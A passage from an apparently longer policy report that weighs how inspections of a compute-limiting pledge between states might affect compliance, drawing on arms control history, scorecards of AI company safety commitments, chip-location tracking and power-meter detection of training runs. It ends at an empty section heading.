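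Both superpowers did roughly what they would have done without the treaty, which supports Downs and colleagues. The case also counts against the hope that trusting a rival will lead it to act in good faith. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said he had assumed the Americans were cheating too, until he visited their old weapons sites in 1991 and found no programme. One official's recollection is weak evidence, but if other officials assumed the same, even limited mutual visits might have removed one reason for cheating.

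Biology is also unusually hard to inspect. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how a technology's civilian uses affect cooperation to restrict it. By Daley's account of the argument, it matters how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian use and how deeply the technology is embedded in ordinary industry. A missile silo is large, fixed and recognisable, whereas a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the building around it may hold valuable trade secrets. Talks on a verification protocol broke down in 2001 also because of disputes over commercial confidentiality, defensive research and export controls. Daley places AI computing clusters between missile silos and fermenters, because they are easy to see but do civilian and military work on the same machines.

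Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, inspectors regularly visit declared weapons sites and chemical plants. Members finished destroying their declared stockpiles under this supervision in 2023. Monitoring is weaker for weapons and sites that members don't declare. Syria joined in 2013 and handed over a stockpile, but its forces used chemical weapons again in later years.

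In such cases, the convention lets any member demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any site in another member state, and the other state can't refuse. No member demanded one in the convention's first 25 years. Governments may have feared the embarrassment of finding nothing, retaliation in kind, or the exposure of their intelligence sources. Coe and Vaynman describe a similar dilemma, in which a state that reveals evidence of cheating may lose the ability to detect it next time.

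A challenge inspection is also an open accusation, whereas a routine visit follows from rules that apply to everyone. Governments have accepted thousands of routine visits but have never requested a challenge inspection. If state A could inspect a suspected data centre only by openly accusing B, it might be similarly reluctant and never use the right. The real detection probability would then be lower than the stated one.

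### Two neighbours inspect each other

Argentina and Brazil both built uranium enrichment plants in secret under military governments. Both refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they called discriminatory because it let five states keep nuclear weapons and subjected the rest to inspection. In 1991 they founded a joint agency to account for their nuclear materials, and each country's inspectors check the other's plants. The International Atomic Energy Agency also gained access under an agreement signed the same year.

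Reciprocity seems to have made inspections acceptable to Argentina and Brazil, whose governments had resisted them for years. Argentina joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. But trust had begun to grow before the inspectors arrived. Both countries had returned to civilian rule, and from 1987 their presidents visited each other's formerly secret nuclear plants. The inspections may have preserved this trust more than they created it.

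Reciprocity did not remove concerns about secrets. In 2004 Brazil hid the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant from international inspectors, saying it had to protect its technology, and the two sides eventually agreed on limited access. A and B would have a harder time than Argentina and Brazil, which had no nuclear weapons and whose rivalry was already fading.

### How much checking counts as adequate

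In 1977 the US Congress required arms control agreements to have "adequate verification". Chayes and Chayes report that officials took this to mean finding significant violations early enough to respond. In a history of nuclear verification that Daley draws on, the political scientist Nancy Gallagher argues that technical evidence alone can't settle what is adequate. Instruments have known limits and their false alarm rates can be measured, but politicians decide how much of the remaining risk to accept.

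Opponents of a treaty can exploit uncertainty about whether monitoring would detect cheating. During the test-ban debates, they warned that a country could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off inside a huge cavity. This was physically possible, but its practicality depended on the geology and on whether the cheater could hide the digging. Opponents stressed the conditions most favourable to cheating, while supporters stressed the difficulties. According to Burr and Montford, new data that made tests seem harder to tell apart from earthquakes later turned out to be mistaken.

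Coe and Vaynman give domestic politics a smaller role. They argue that sceptics at home block treaties only because fear of espionage rules out the monitoring that would satisfy them. Their theory explains the final form of the 1963 treaty well, since the treaty covered only tests that each side could detect without inspectors. It explains the gap between three and seven inspections less well, because both sides had accepted some inspectors and four more visits would probably have exposed few more secrets.

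The two explanations can also reinforce each other. In Daley's account, fear of spying limits access, which leaves doubts. The doubters demand more access, and that makes the fear worse. Starting with weak inspections could therefore make a compute pledge politically harder to keep, even if neither state resented the inspectors.

Governments have nevertheless tolerated serious violations. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a radar at Krasnoyarsk that clearly broke the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. The United States protested for years and linked the dispute to future agreements, but it stayed in the treaty, and Moscow eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar. Conditional cooperation between states may therefore survive violations better than it did among the Colombian villagers, who stopped restraining themselves once they saw others exceeding the limit. Chayes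 and Chayes still suspect that a treaty could collapse if enough members, or one major power, broke it badly enough.

### Fear of spying and resentment at distrust

A government that resists inspection may be hiding a violation, protecting other secrets, or taking offence at the suspicion. Only the last of these resembles the reaction of the agents in Falk and Kosfeld's experiment. Changing how an inspection is conducted should help to distinguish a government that fears spying from one that is offended.

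| Change to the inspection | If the state fears spying | If the state resents distrust |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors see fewer secrets but detect as much | Objection weakens | Objection persists |
| The other side accepts the same inspection | Objection persists | Objection weakens |
| Inspectors stay away from the most sensitive sites | Objection weakens | Objection persists |

Most of the evidence suggests that states resist inspection because they fear spying, rather than because they feel insulted. The INF negotiators made progress once a sensor could protect the design of permitted missiles. American officials disliked the American proposal when they pictured Soviet inspectors in American factories, and they can hardly have felt insulted by their own side's proposal.

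Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is an even stronger case. Coe and Vaynman report that almost all the inspections Iraq obstructed involved Saddam Hussein's palaces or the office that handled his personal security. The CIA had infiltrated inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but American officials took its resistance as proof that the programmes continued, and this mistake contributed to the invasion of 2003. If B keeps inspectors out of a data centre, A should not treat the refusal as strong evidence of a hidden training run.

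In the 1960s, non-nuclear states objected that they alone would face inspections. President Lyndon Johnson responded in 1967 by offering to open American civilian nuclear plants to the same international inspectors. The offer did little to improve detection, since the United States already had nuclear weapons, but it addressed the objecting states' concerns about fairness and commercial disadvantage.

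Some objections to inspections combine a fear of being targeted with a grievance. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* records that in 2023 Russia suspended its part in the transparency process of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. President Vladimir Putin complained that Americans wanted to inspect bomber bases that Ukraine had attacked with Western help. The war probably mattered more than any dislike of inspections, which Russia had accepted for years.

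In none of these cases did a government that had been complying begin to cheat because inspectors arrived. Such a reaction would be hard to detect, and states prone to it may never sign. North Korea comes closest. In 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency demanded a special inspection of two undeclared sites, relying partly on American satellite images. North Korea accused the agency of serving Washington and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But earlier samples were inconsistent with North Korea's account of how much plutonium it had produced, so it probably had a violation to hide in addition to its grievance against the agency.

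## How governments and AI companies have responded to checks so far

AI companies have made public safety promises since 2023, but at first nobody was responsible for checking whether they kept them. Governments have since proposed checks on chips and companies, but few have started. Most of the evidence therefore concerns unmonitored promises, or reactions to monitoring that had not yet begun.

### Scoring the promises of 2023 and 2024

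In 2023 the White House obtained voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in 2024. The companies' promises included testing their models for dangerous abilities and protecting model weights, the internal numbers of a trained model, which a thief could use to run it. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores each company on documents that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each company separately and agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

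The average company satisfied 53% of the indicators. OpenAI satisfied 25 of the 30, and Apple satisfied four. The average score for protecting model weights was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

A zero means that a company published too little evidence, so it may have kept the promise without publicizing it. That is plausible for security, where details could help a thief. It is less plausible for rewards to outsiders who report flaws, where eight companies also scored zero, because a company that offers a reward wants people to know about it. Other scores were too generous. Fourteen companies got full scores for marking sound and images as AI-generated, many of them because they made no such models.

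The first seven companies to sign scored an average of 69%, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were closer to what the early signers already did. Nobody scored the companies before they signed, or scored similar companies that never signed, so the results can't show whether the commitments changed anything.

The next round of promises was easier to check. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which set out the risks they would not accept and how they would respond as a model approached them. Soon after the February 2025 deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, reported that ten of the 16 had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated list kept by a nonprofit that tests AI models, names 12 companies with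 published frameworks and six signatories without one. IBM and Samsung had published narrower documents.

A company that publishes a framework isn't necessarily bound by it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the 12 frameworks with 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development, so an outsider often couldn't tell whether a company had broken its commitments. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median.

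The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the newest scorecard, covers safety practices in general and uses evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts graded nine companies, eight of which the institute had also graded the previous winter. Among those eight, Meta's grade rose, four companies' grades fell and three stayed the same. The grades depend on judgement, and they partly measure agreement with campaigners because one of the 37 indicators records whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence.

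| What the scorecard graded | Date | Companies | Best | Median | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published evidence of keeping the White House commitments | Evidence to December 2024 | 16 | 83% | 50% | 13% |
| Fulfilment of the Seoul promise | February 2025 | 16 | B− | Not given | F |
| Content of published safety frameworks | December 2025 | 12 | 34% | 18% | 8% |
| Safety practices in general | July 2026 | 9 | C+ | D− | F |

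The scales differ, so the rows don't show a trend. But the index does document one clear change in conduct. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had pledged to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger thresholds, and all four have since weakened or dropped that pledge. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Anthropic changed its pledge in version 3.0 of its policy, which METR's *Published company policies* dates to February 2026.

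Conditional cooperators would behave this way if they stopped expecting others to hold back. So would self-interested companies if their promises became burdensome and breaking them carried no penalty. In either case, the promises weakened even though there were no checks to crowd them out, which counts against the idea that unmonitored commitments last on their own. The companies at least rewrote their promises openly, so outsiders could see the change.

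By mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development. According to the Future of Life Institute, they attached the condition that well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stop at the same time on verifiable terms. The companies present verification as a way to make restraint possible, not as an insult. But they risk little by stating a condition that nobody expects to be met, so this is weak evidence of how they would treat real inspectors.

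### OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to study how to control AI systems far more intelligent than people. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". This was a pledge to reallocate compute, which is the hardest kind to check.

OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that half a dozen anonymous sources familiar with the team's work said it never came close to receiving 20%. Managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between the quarterly budget rounds. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. In 2026 Tech Brew summarised a New Yorker report that put the team's share at about 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware.

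OpenAI disputes that it broke the promise. In 2024 it wrote to US senators that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company and that it was still being kept. The original announcement gives this some support, since OpenAI said there that it expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI introduced the team and the 20% together, and its answer to the senators gave no amount that anyone could check.

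The wording also left the schedule open. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether to expect 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or most of it at the end. On the most literal reading, OpenAI has until July 2027 to deliver. The baseline matters just as much. If OpenAI had 100 units of compute in July 2023 and doubled its capacity every year, 20 units would be 20% of its capacity at the start but only 2.5% three years later.

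Even an inspector with full access to OpenAI's records could not have settled the dispute without agreed definitions of safety work, the baseline and the schedule. Outsiders learned what they know from insiders, about ten months after the promise. Those insiders might easily have stayed silent, because departing employees had to sign agreements that let the company take back their shares if they criticised it. OpenAI said it had never enforced that clause and would change its exit paperwork.

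### The dispute over tracking Nvidia chips

A proposal to check the location of chips drew a sharper reaction. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have found ways around the rules. In 2025, lawmakers from both parties backed the Chip Security Act. According to TechRepublic's *China Investigates NVIDIA's H20 Chips for Surveillance Risks*, it would require makers of advanced chips to build in ways to confirm where exported chips end up and detect tampering. The Trump administration supported the idea.

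A location check can work by having a server at a known place send the chip a message and time its signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. The check shows roughly where the chip is, but not what it is computing or who is renting it.

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain the alleged risk of "backdoors", or hidden ways into a device, in its H20 chip. Nvidia had designed the H20 for Chinese customers to comply with US export rules. In a statement quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025), the regulator mentioned American calls for location tracking. It also asserted, citing unnamed US experts, that Nvidia's chips already had mature technology for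 tracking and remote shutdown.

Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, responded to the Chinese accusations in a blog post, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*. He wrote that the chips had no backdoor or kill switch and that company policy would not allow one. He pointed to the Clipper Chip as a warning. This was a 1990s US government plan for an encryption chip to which officials would have held spare keys.

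By December 2025 Nvidia had built location-verification software that customers could choose to use. Software experts quoted in Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025) thought it possible to verify location without weakening a chip's security. But an optional check does little to stop smugglers, because they can decline it. It would work better if honest buyers accepted it, so that refusing attracted suspicion.

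That same week, President Trump said he would allow exports to China of the H200, a more powerful chip. Foreign policy experts doubted that Beijing would let Chinese companies buy it. In September 2026, C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, reported that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China through university purchases and shipments via Southeast Asia.

China's reaction has at least three possible explanations. The regulator itself cited security. A state that runs important systems on foreign chips has reason to worry about a component that responds to signals from abroad, and a remote shutdown in a crisis would be worse than spying. Governments had similar security concerns in arms control, where they mostly resisted inspections because they feared what inspectors would learn. But the regulator published no evidence that the H20 had such a component.

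The summons may also have served industrial policy. A public warning about the H20 steers Chinese buyers towards domestic chips, and TechRepublic notes that China had begun to hedge against dependence on Nvidia before the dispute. The doubts about the H200 in December fit this explanation, because they persisted even though Nvidia had issued a denial and the chip's location check was optional. They also fit the security explanation if Beijing did not believe Nvidia.

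The record contains the least evidence of resentment at being distrusted. The proposal did single out foreign buyers and offered China no equivalent check on American chips, which could have caused offence, but the regulator complained about data security, not fairness. Security and industrial policy probably both played a part. If Beijing still discouraged companies from buying chips after Chinese engineers had examined their location software and found it safe, that would suggest industrial policy mattered more.

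The episode shows how a proposed check can reduce its own coverage. Suppose American chips make up 60% of a country's AI computing capacity and all of them report their location. If the country responds to the tracking requirement by replacing half of them with domestic chips, tracking covers only 30% of its capacity, and the rest is harder to monitor than before. The episode can't show crowding out, however, because China had never promised to do without restricted chips and so had no voluntary compliance to lose.

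### Outside auditors

The companies that signed the White House accord of September 2026 agreed to let outsiders examine their safety controls, but the accord set no dates. On 3 December the administration's AI task force met the six signatories and announced the deadlines described earlier for safety teams, auditors and internal standards. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that each company must also announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December. The companies will only "aim" to hold the January board review.

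Stan also notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet every deadline without completing an audit. The checks are also narrow in scope. The White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, describes controls meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways.

Signatories welcomed the audits, at least in public. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll published a week before the signing, three-quarters of Americans thought AI companies had not done enough to prevent major damage. Audits are useful to a company that expects the public to doubt it, because an outsider's approval is more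 convincing than the company's own assurances.

The companies also had reason to expect compulsory rules if they refused. The White House was considering giving the accord legal force, and California had passed a law on audit standards that month. Short and Toffel found that industrial plants were less likely to keep self-policing commitments made under an explicit threat of penalties. If AI companies behave similarly, some of the enthusiasm they showed in September may fade after the first critical audit.

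Critics said the audits could do too little. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, welcomed independent auditors but wanted them to report to a federal agency instead of company leaders, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, answered complaints about the lack of penalties by saying that security laws would punish negligent companies. Safety advocates replied that those laws apply only after the damage is done. Khanna's point matters more for deterrence, because if an auditor's findings go only to the company that hired it, the audit may detect a violation that no one outside the company hears about.

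The companies had until the end of December just to hire auditors, so nobody can yet say whether auditing has made them more or less forthcoming. The closest available evidence is how they have responded to being graded. In December 2025, five leading companies answered the Future of Life Institute's survey for the first time, as Cumming (2025) reported in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*. Five of the nine companies in the July 2026 index also answered. They included Meta, which got a D+, and the Chinese company Z.ai, which got a D−, so poor grades evidently did not deter every company.

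The five companies that answered also hold the top five places in the index. Safer companies may be more open, or answering may raise a company's grade by giving reviewers more to credit. If the second explanation is right, companies can benefit from disclosing information even under light outside scrutiny, provided that reviewers treat silence as a bad sign.

### Anthropic's delay

One signatory has since announced a restraint that the accord did not require. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. He said that Anthropic would use the time for security and alignment (making models behave as their developers intend) and that no incident had prompted the decision. Smaller-scale research continued.

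Anthropic acted without waiting for its competitors, something companies had avoided promising in their earlier statements about a pause. The effect is probably small. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

The delay is weak evidence of crowding in, where the prospect of audits makes a company more willing to restrain itself. The auditors had not started work, and Amodei was also campaigning for legislation to slow the most advanced AI development, so a visible sacrifice would have helped make his case. Outsiders also can't tell how much Anthropic gave up, because they don't know when it would otherwise have started or what its chips are doing in the meantime. Under the reference case's duty to declare, inspectors could at least look for signs of a large undeclared run before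 January, although partial monitoring might miss one.

### What a fair comparison would need

Only six companies signed the accord, and the deadlines were announced about nine weeks later. Any change in the companies' conduct during that time could have come from public pressure, new laws or stronger models.

A rough comparison of companies inside and outside the accord may become possible in 2027. The evidence in the July index predates the accord, so it offers a baseline. Five of the nine companies it graded have since joined, if xAI counts through its parent company, SpaceX, while Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral have not. If audits encourage openness, the five should increase their disclosure from June levels more than the other four do.

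With so few companies, only a very lopsided result would mean much. Suppose four of the five signatories became more open and only one of the other four did. If the accord had no effect and the five improvements fell at random among the nine companies, the signatories would still do at least that well about one time in six. The two groups also answer to different laws, since all five signatories are American, while three of the others are Chinese and one is French.

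## Applying the evidence to a partly monitored compute pledge

Nobody has yet inspected compliance with a compute pledge between states, so any forecast for A and B has to be based on evidence about students, taxpayers, chemical companies and missile treaties. How much of that evidence applies depends partly on whether governments and companies react to checks as individuals do.

### Who would react to a sign of distrust

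Explanations of crowding out based on inference should also apply to governments. If A's demand for inspections suggests that A itself plans to race, B's analysts can infer this even if they don't feel insulted.

Resentment is harder to attribute to an organisation than to a person, and the evidence from companies and governments shows little sign of it. If resentment affects a compute pledge, it probably does so through particular people in B.

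Officials decide what goes into a declaration. Senior officials would probably weigh the risks of a large secret run even without inspections, so inspections can do little to make that decision more calculated. A junior official who decides whether two linked runs count as one has more room to be generous or grudging. Inspections are therefore more likely to lose A some borderline declarations than to provoke a secret programme.

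Engineers can help detect violations because they know what the chips were used for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* counts whistleblower programmes and staff interviews among the checks that states could introduce soonest, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Suppose 50 engineers know about a hidden run and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is about 39%. If intrusive inspections led engineers to see the inspectors as opponents, and each engineer's chance of reporting fell to 0.5%, the chance of at least one report would drop to about 22%. Crowding out could then reduce both the chance of detection and the willingness to comply.

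A deal needs domestic political support, even though few members of the public ever meet an inspector. Daley expects politicians, security services and bureaucracies at home to exploit doubts about the other side's compliance. If so, critics in A would complain less about the insult of being inspected than about how little A's own inspectors can see.

Checks therefore probably displace less voluntary compliance among states than they did in the laboratory. Any estimate of how much less is a guess, so calculations have to use several values.

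### What compute monitoring could detect

The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things that outsiders can verify now or soon. Harack and colleagues are more cautious, judging that states can't yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could after about five years of serious effort. Monitoring devices outside the chips might take only several months of focused work to build and install, far less time than adding new features to the chips themselves.

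Until then, inspectors would have to rely on access. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras in declared data centres immediately, and that such access can often make up for missing technology. They would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres, which may be hard to find. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) sort the options into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches. These differ in maturity, and the paper calls for more research and testing to find arrangements that both governments would accept.

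*Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides verification into four tasks. Inspectors must confirm that declared computing happened as declared, that it followed the rules, that known data centres ran no other large-scale computing, and that no large undeclared cluster exists. All four tasks concern projects that use thousands of chips for months, so smaller projects would escape notice.

The best recent figures concern the third task. When thousands of chips train a model together, they alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a steady rhythm. Serving a finished model to users doesn't produce this rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, developed a method that tracks the rhythm as it drifts, using a meter on the site's power supply that the operator doesn't control.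 In their simulations, it detected at least 96% of training runs that operators made no attempt to hide, with a 1% false-alarm rate. Against the strongest of eight concealment strategies, it detected at least 87% of runs over a day of observation, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In small-scale tests, that strategy required 93% to 267% more compute to train a model equally well.

These results come from simulated data centres, and other work with a similar rhythm can cause false alarms. Measurements closer to the chips have done about as well. Kimpson and colleagues cite one method that separated training from other work with 97% accuracy and another that reached 98.2%, though the second method's accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% when operators disguised the hardest cases.

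Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per site per day, inspectors watching 100 sites every day for a year would get about 37 false alarms. If operators hid five runs in that year and the meters caught 87% of them, only about one alarm in ten would be genuine. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore suggests responding in steps, starting with a request for clarification, then a closer investigation, then more intrusive checks, a temporary pause of the site or a partial penalty.

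A meter also works only where someone has installed it. The 87% figure matters to B only if hiding a whole data centre is harder than hiding a run inside a declared one. Operators might divide a large job into smaller ones, but Seferis and Fist conclude in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that cloud companies could probably recognise this.

### What audited disclosures could add

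A meter can show that a site is training a model but not why, so it can't verify a promise to move compute from one purpose to another. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how they divide their compute and that outside auditors check the reports. The auditors would confirm that the compute they can see matches the report and that the company has no compute they can't see.

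Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how companies could report their compute use. Each company would log every job, including who ran it, on which chips and for how long. It would convert usage on different chips into a common unit and separate work that makes models more capable from everything else. In their example of a company today, 64% of compute goes to research on capabilities and 19% to serving customers. About every two weeks, the company would publish the totals, along with an estimate of the error and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve.

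Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown. They estimate that additional auditing measures could keep the error at about 6% even when companies have strong reasons to misreport. That figure is closer to a margin within which a company could cheat unnoticed than to a 94% chance of catching a cheat. Larsen and Dean's blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) considers a 15% cap on capabilities research, which they estimate would delay an "intelligence explosion", a period of very fast AI progress driven by AI itself, by a year. If the error means six percentage points of total compute, a company could report 15% and use 21%. That is 40% more than the cap allows, but about a third of the 64% in the example.

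The 6% comes from an argument about how auditing would work, not from a trial audit. Larsen and Dean published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and they say they are not very confident in any particular detail.

Dean and Larsen also expect that if false disclosures brought legal liability, chief executives and boards would want to be sure their staff had given them correct figures, and would probably start checking for themselves. A published baseline and agreed categories would have prevented much of the dispute over OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute. A government laboratory has no shareholders or securities regulator, so under a pledge between states, officials would need some other reason to check their own reports.

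### A break-even example

A simple example shows how accurate monitoring has to be to make up for lost commitment. Suppose that without checks, 60% of parties keep a pledge out of commitment and the other 40% cheat. Introducing checks lowers the committed share to 50%. The other 50% are calculators, who comply only if they don't expect to gain by cheating. Their gains from successful cheating are spread evenly from 0 to 20, and each loses 40 if caught.

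By the deterrence formula, a calculator complies if its gain is no more than 40 × p/(1 − p), where p is the detection probability. A 5% detection probability deters only calculators with gains below about 2.1, roughly a tenth of them, and total compliance falls from 60% to about 55%. A 20% probability deters those with gains below 10, which is half of them, and total compliance rises to 75%. Total compliance stays at 60% when the detection probability is about 9%.

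The table shows how the result changes with the amount of commitment that checks destroy.

| Detection probability | No commitment lost | 3 points lost | 10 points lost | 20 points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 5% | 64% | 62% | 55% | 46% |
| 10% | 69% | 67% | 61% | 53% |
| 20% | 80% | 79% | 75% | 70% |
| Break-even point | None | 3.4% | 9% | 14% |

Even if checks made every committed party comply only when it expected to benefit, the break-even point would be only 23%. The example therefore gives little support to the idea that inspections must be nearly perfect to be worthwhile. The evidence on organisations best fits the columns with small losses, and people subject to the German church tax showed no crowding out.

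The size of the penalty affects the result more than the loss of commitment does. With 10 points of commitment lost, reducing the penalty for a party that is caught from 40 to 10 raises the break-even point from 9% to about 29%. Most AI pledges of 2026 name no penalty, so their consequences for violators may be weaker than their ability to detect violations.

Counting cheats also ignores that checks deter the most valuable violations last. If the harm to others is proportional to the cheat's gain, this raises the break-even point from 9% to about 18%.

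The example also assumes that parties ignore one another. Suppose instead that they can see the overall compliance rate, and that each point it rises or falls leads conditional cooperators to move it another half point in the same direction, and so on. The fall at 5% detection then doubles, taking compliance to about 51%, and the rise at 20% detection takes it to 90%. The break-even point stays the same, but misjudging whether monitoring is above or below it does more harm. In a pledge between two states, the percentages are best read as the chance that B declares a given run.

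### Choosing checks that cost less commitment

When checks bind both states, each reveals less about its opinion of the other, and both get some evidence of compliance. Argentina and Brazil accepted inspectors on these terms. But even under equal rules, the state that leads in AI reveals more valuable secrets and learns less from its rival's declarations, so it may want something extra in return, such as a guarantee that its inspectors can also work independently. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach in a draft treaty led by the United States and China, under which a shared technical body coordinates verification and each of the two countries also makes its own checks.

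A fixed rule removes another source of offence. Limits that came from the rules of an experiment did not reduce generosity the way limits chosen by a partner did. Random selection is one such rule, and it can also be accurate. Dean and Larsen suggest that each disclosure describe about 30 projects labelled as something other than capabilities research, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they use. If a tenth of the compute under those labels went to capabilities research, the sample would include at least one mislabelled project about 96% of the time. If the true share were 1%, a single sample would include one only 26% of the time, but 26 samples over a year would almost certainly include at least one. The auditor would still have to recognise a mislabelled project when it appeared.

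A joint body could run the selection, so that neither government decides whom to suspect. Daley proposes a technical secretariat, governed by both sides, that would compare records of chip use with chip inventories and ask for access when they don't match. Harack and colleagues suggest a neutral data centre that both sides help to build and secure. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, recommends that the United States build a fully verifiable data centre, which could be a first step. But a body under joint control may never agree that one of the two governments has cheated. Daley therefore wants the parties to define a significant breach and its consequences before anyone is accused of one.

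Limiting what inspectors learn addresses the fear of spying, which has been the main objection to arms inspections. In the neutral data centre, software could test B's records and report only whether they comply. B would first send a short code computed from each record, which would expose any later alteration without revealing the contents. Limiting what inspectors learn does little for a state that resents being suspected, but mutual checks and fixed rules already address that resentment.

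Strengthening the checks on a schedule is the hardest choice to judge, because weak checks may lower compliance until stronger ones follow. Suppose the detection probability in the example is 5% in the first year, 12% in the second and 20% in the third. Compliance is then about 55%, 64% and 75%, an average of 65%, compared with 60% without checks. If the programme stalls after the first year, compliance stays at 55%.

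*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives some reason to think a schedule is practical. Its author guesses that developers would need at least a year to adapt to some early restrictions, by which time governments might have more robust features ready. The guess does not hold if AI is by then rapidly speeding up its own development.

A weak start would be less risky if the agreement asked for little at first. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests requiring companies to devote about 5% of their compute to safety research that they publish. At that level, it would matter little if companies spent the whole share on capabilities instead. The requirement could later rise to 25%. A smaller requirement also makes cheating less profitable. If gains in the example ran only from 0 to 10, the break-even point would fall from 9%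 to just under 5%.

The other is to preserve records for later checks. If the codes that fix B's first-year records allow a separate 20% check in the third year, the total probability of detecting a first-year violation rises from 5% to 24%. A late discovery can't stop the run, but the prospect of one could deter it. Agreeing on the whole schedule in advance would also keep B from reading a later increase as a sign that inspectors had found something.

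### Whether better monitoring makes agreement easier

Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, argue that better verification makes more agreements possible, because governments hesitate to restrain themselves when they can't tell whether a rival will do the same. They accept that AI is harder to inspect than uranium, because computations leave no physical traces and nobody can calculate how often inspectors should visit. Nuclear inspectors base the frequency of their visits on how long a state would need to make enough material for a weapon.

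Daley objects that better monitoring can also make agreement harder. AI systems that find a forbidden training run in B's data can also infer details such as how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable B's chips are. Better methods can reveal still more from stored data years later. This gives B more reason to withhold data, which feeds the cycle of doubt and demands for access that Daley describes in arms control.

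An example with invented numbers shows when each view is correct. Suppose each unit of data that B shares adds 0.5 percentage points to A's detection probability and does B 0.3 points of harm by revealing other secrets. A insists on a detection probability of 20%, so it needs at least 40 units. B will tolerate 18 points of harm, so it will share up to 60, and they can agree on any amount in between. Better analysis then raises both the detection gain and the harm to 0.6 per unit. A now needs about 33 units, but B will share at most 30, so they cannot agree. If the harm had stayed at 0.3, the range would have widened to between 33 and 60 units.

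The disagreement is therefore about whether engineers can improve detection without also improving espionage. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse have in mind a secure processor next to each chip that checks the rules and blocks forbidden computations, so that little information needs to leave the building. Daley asks for something similar, which he calls filterability, meaning that the answer about compliance should be separable from everything else and B should be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but nobody has shown that a whole system would hold up against a hostile state. Filtering official inspections also would not limit what A's intelligence agencies infer from other sources.

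### Whether weak checks create false confidence

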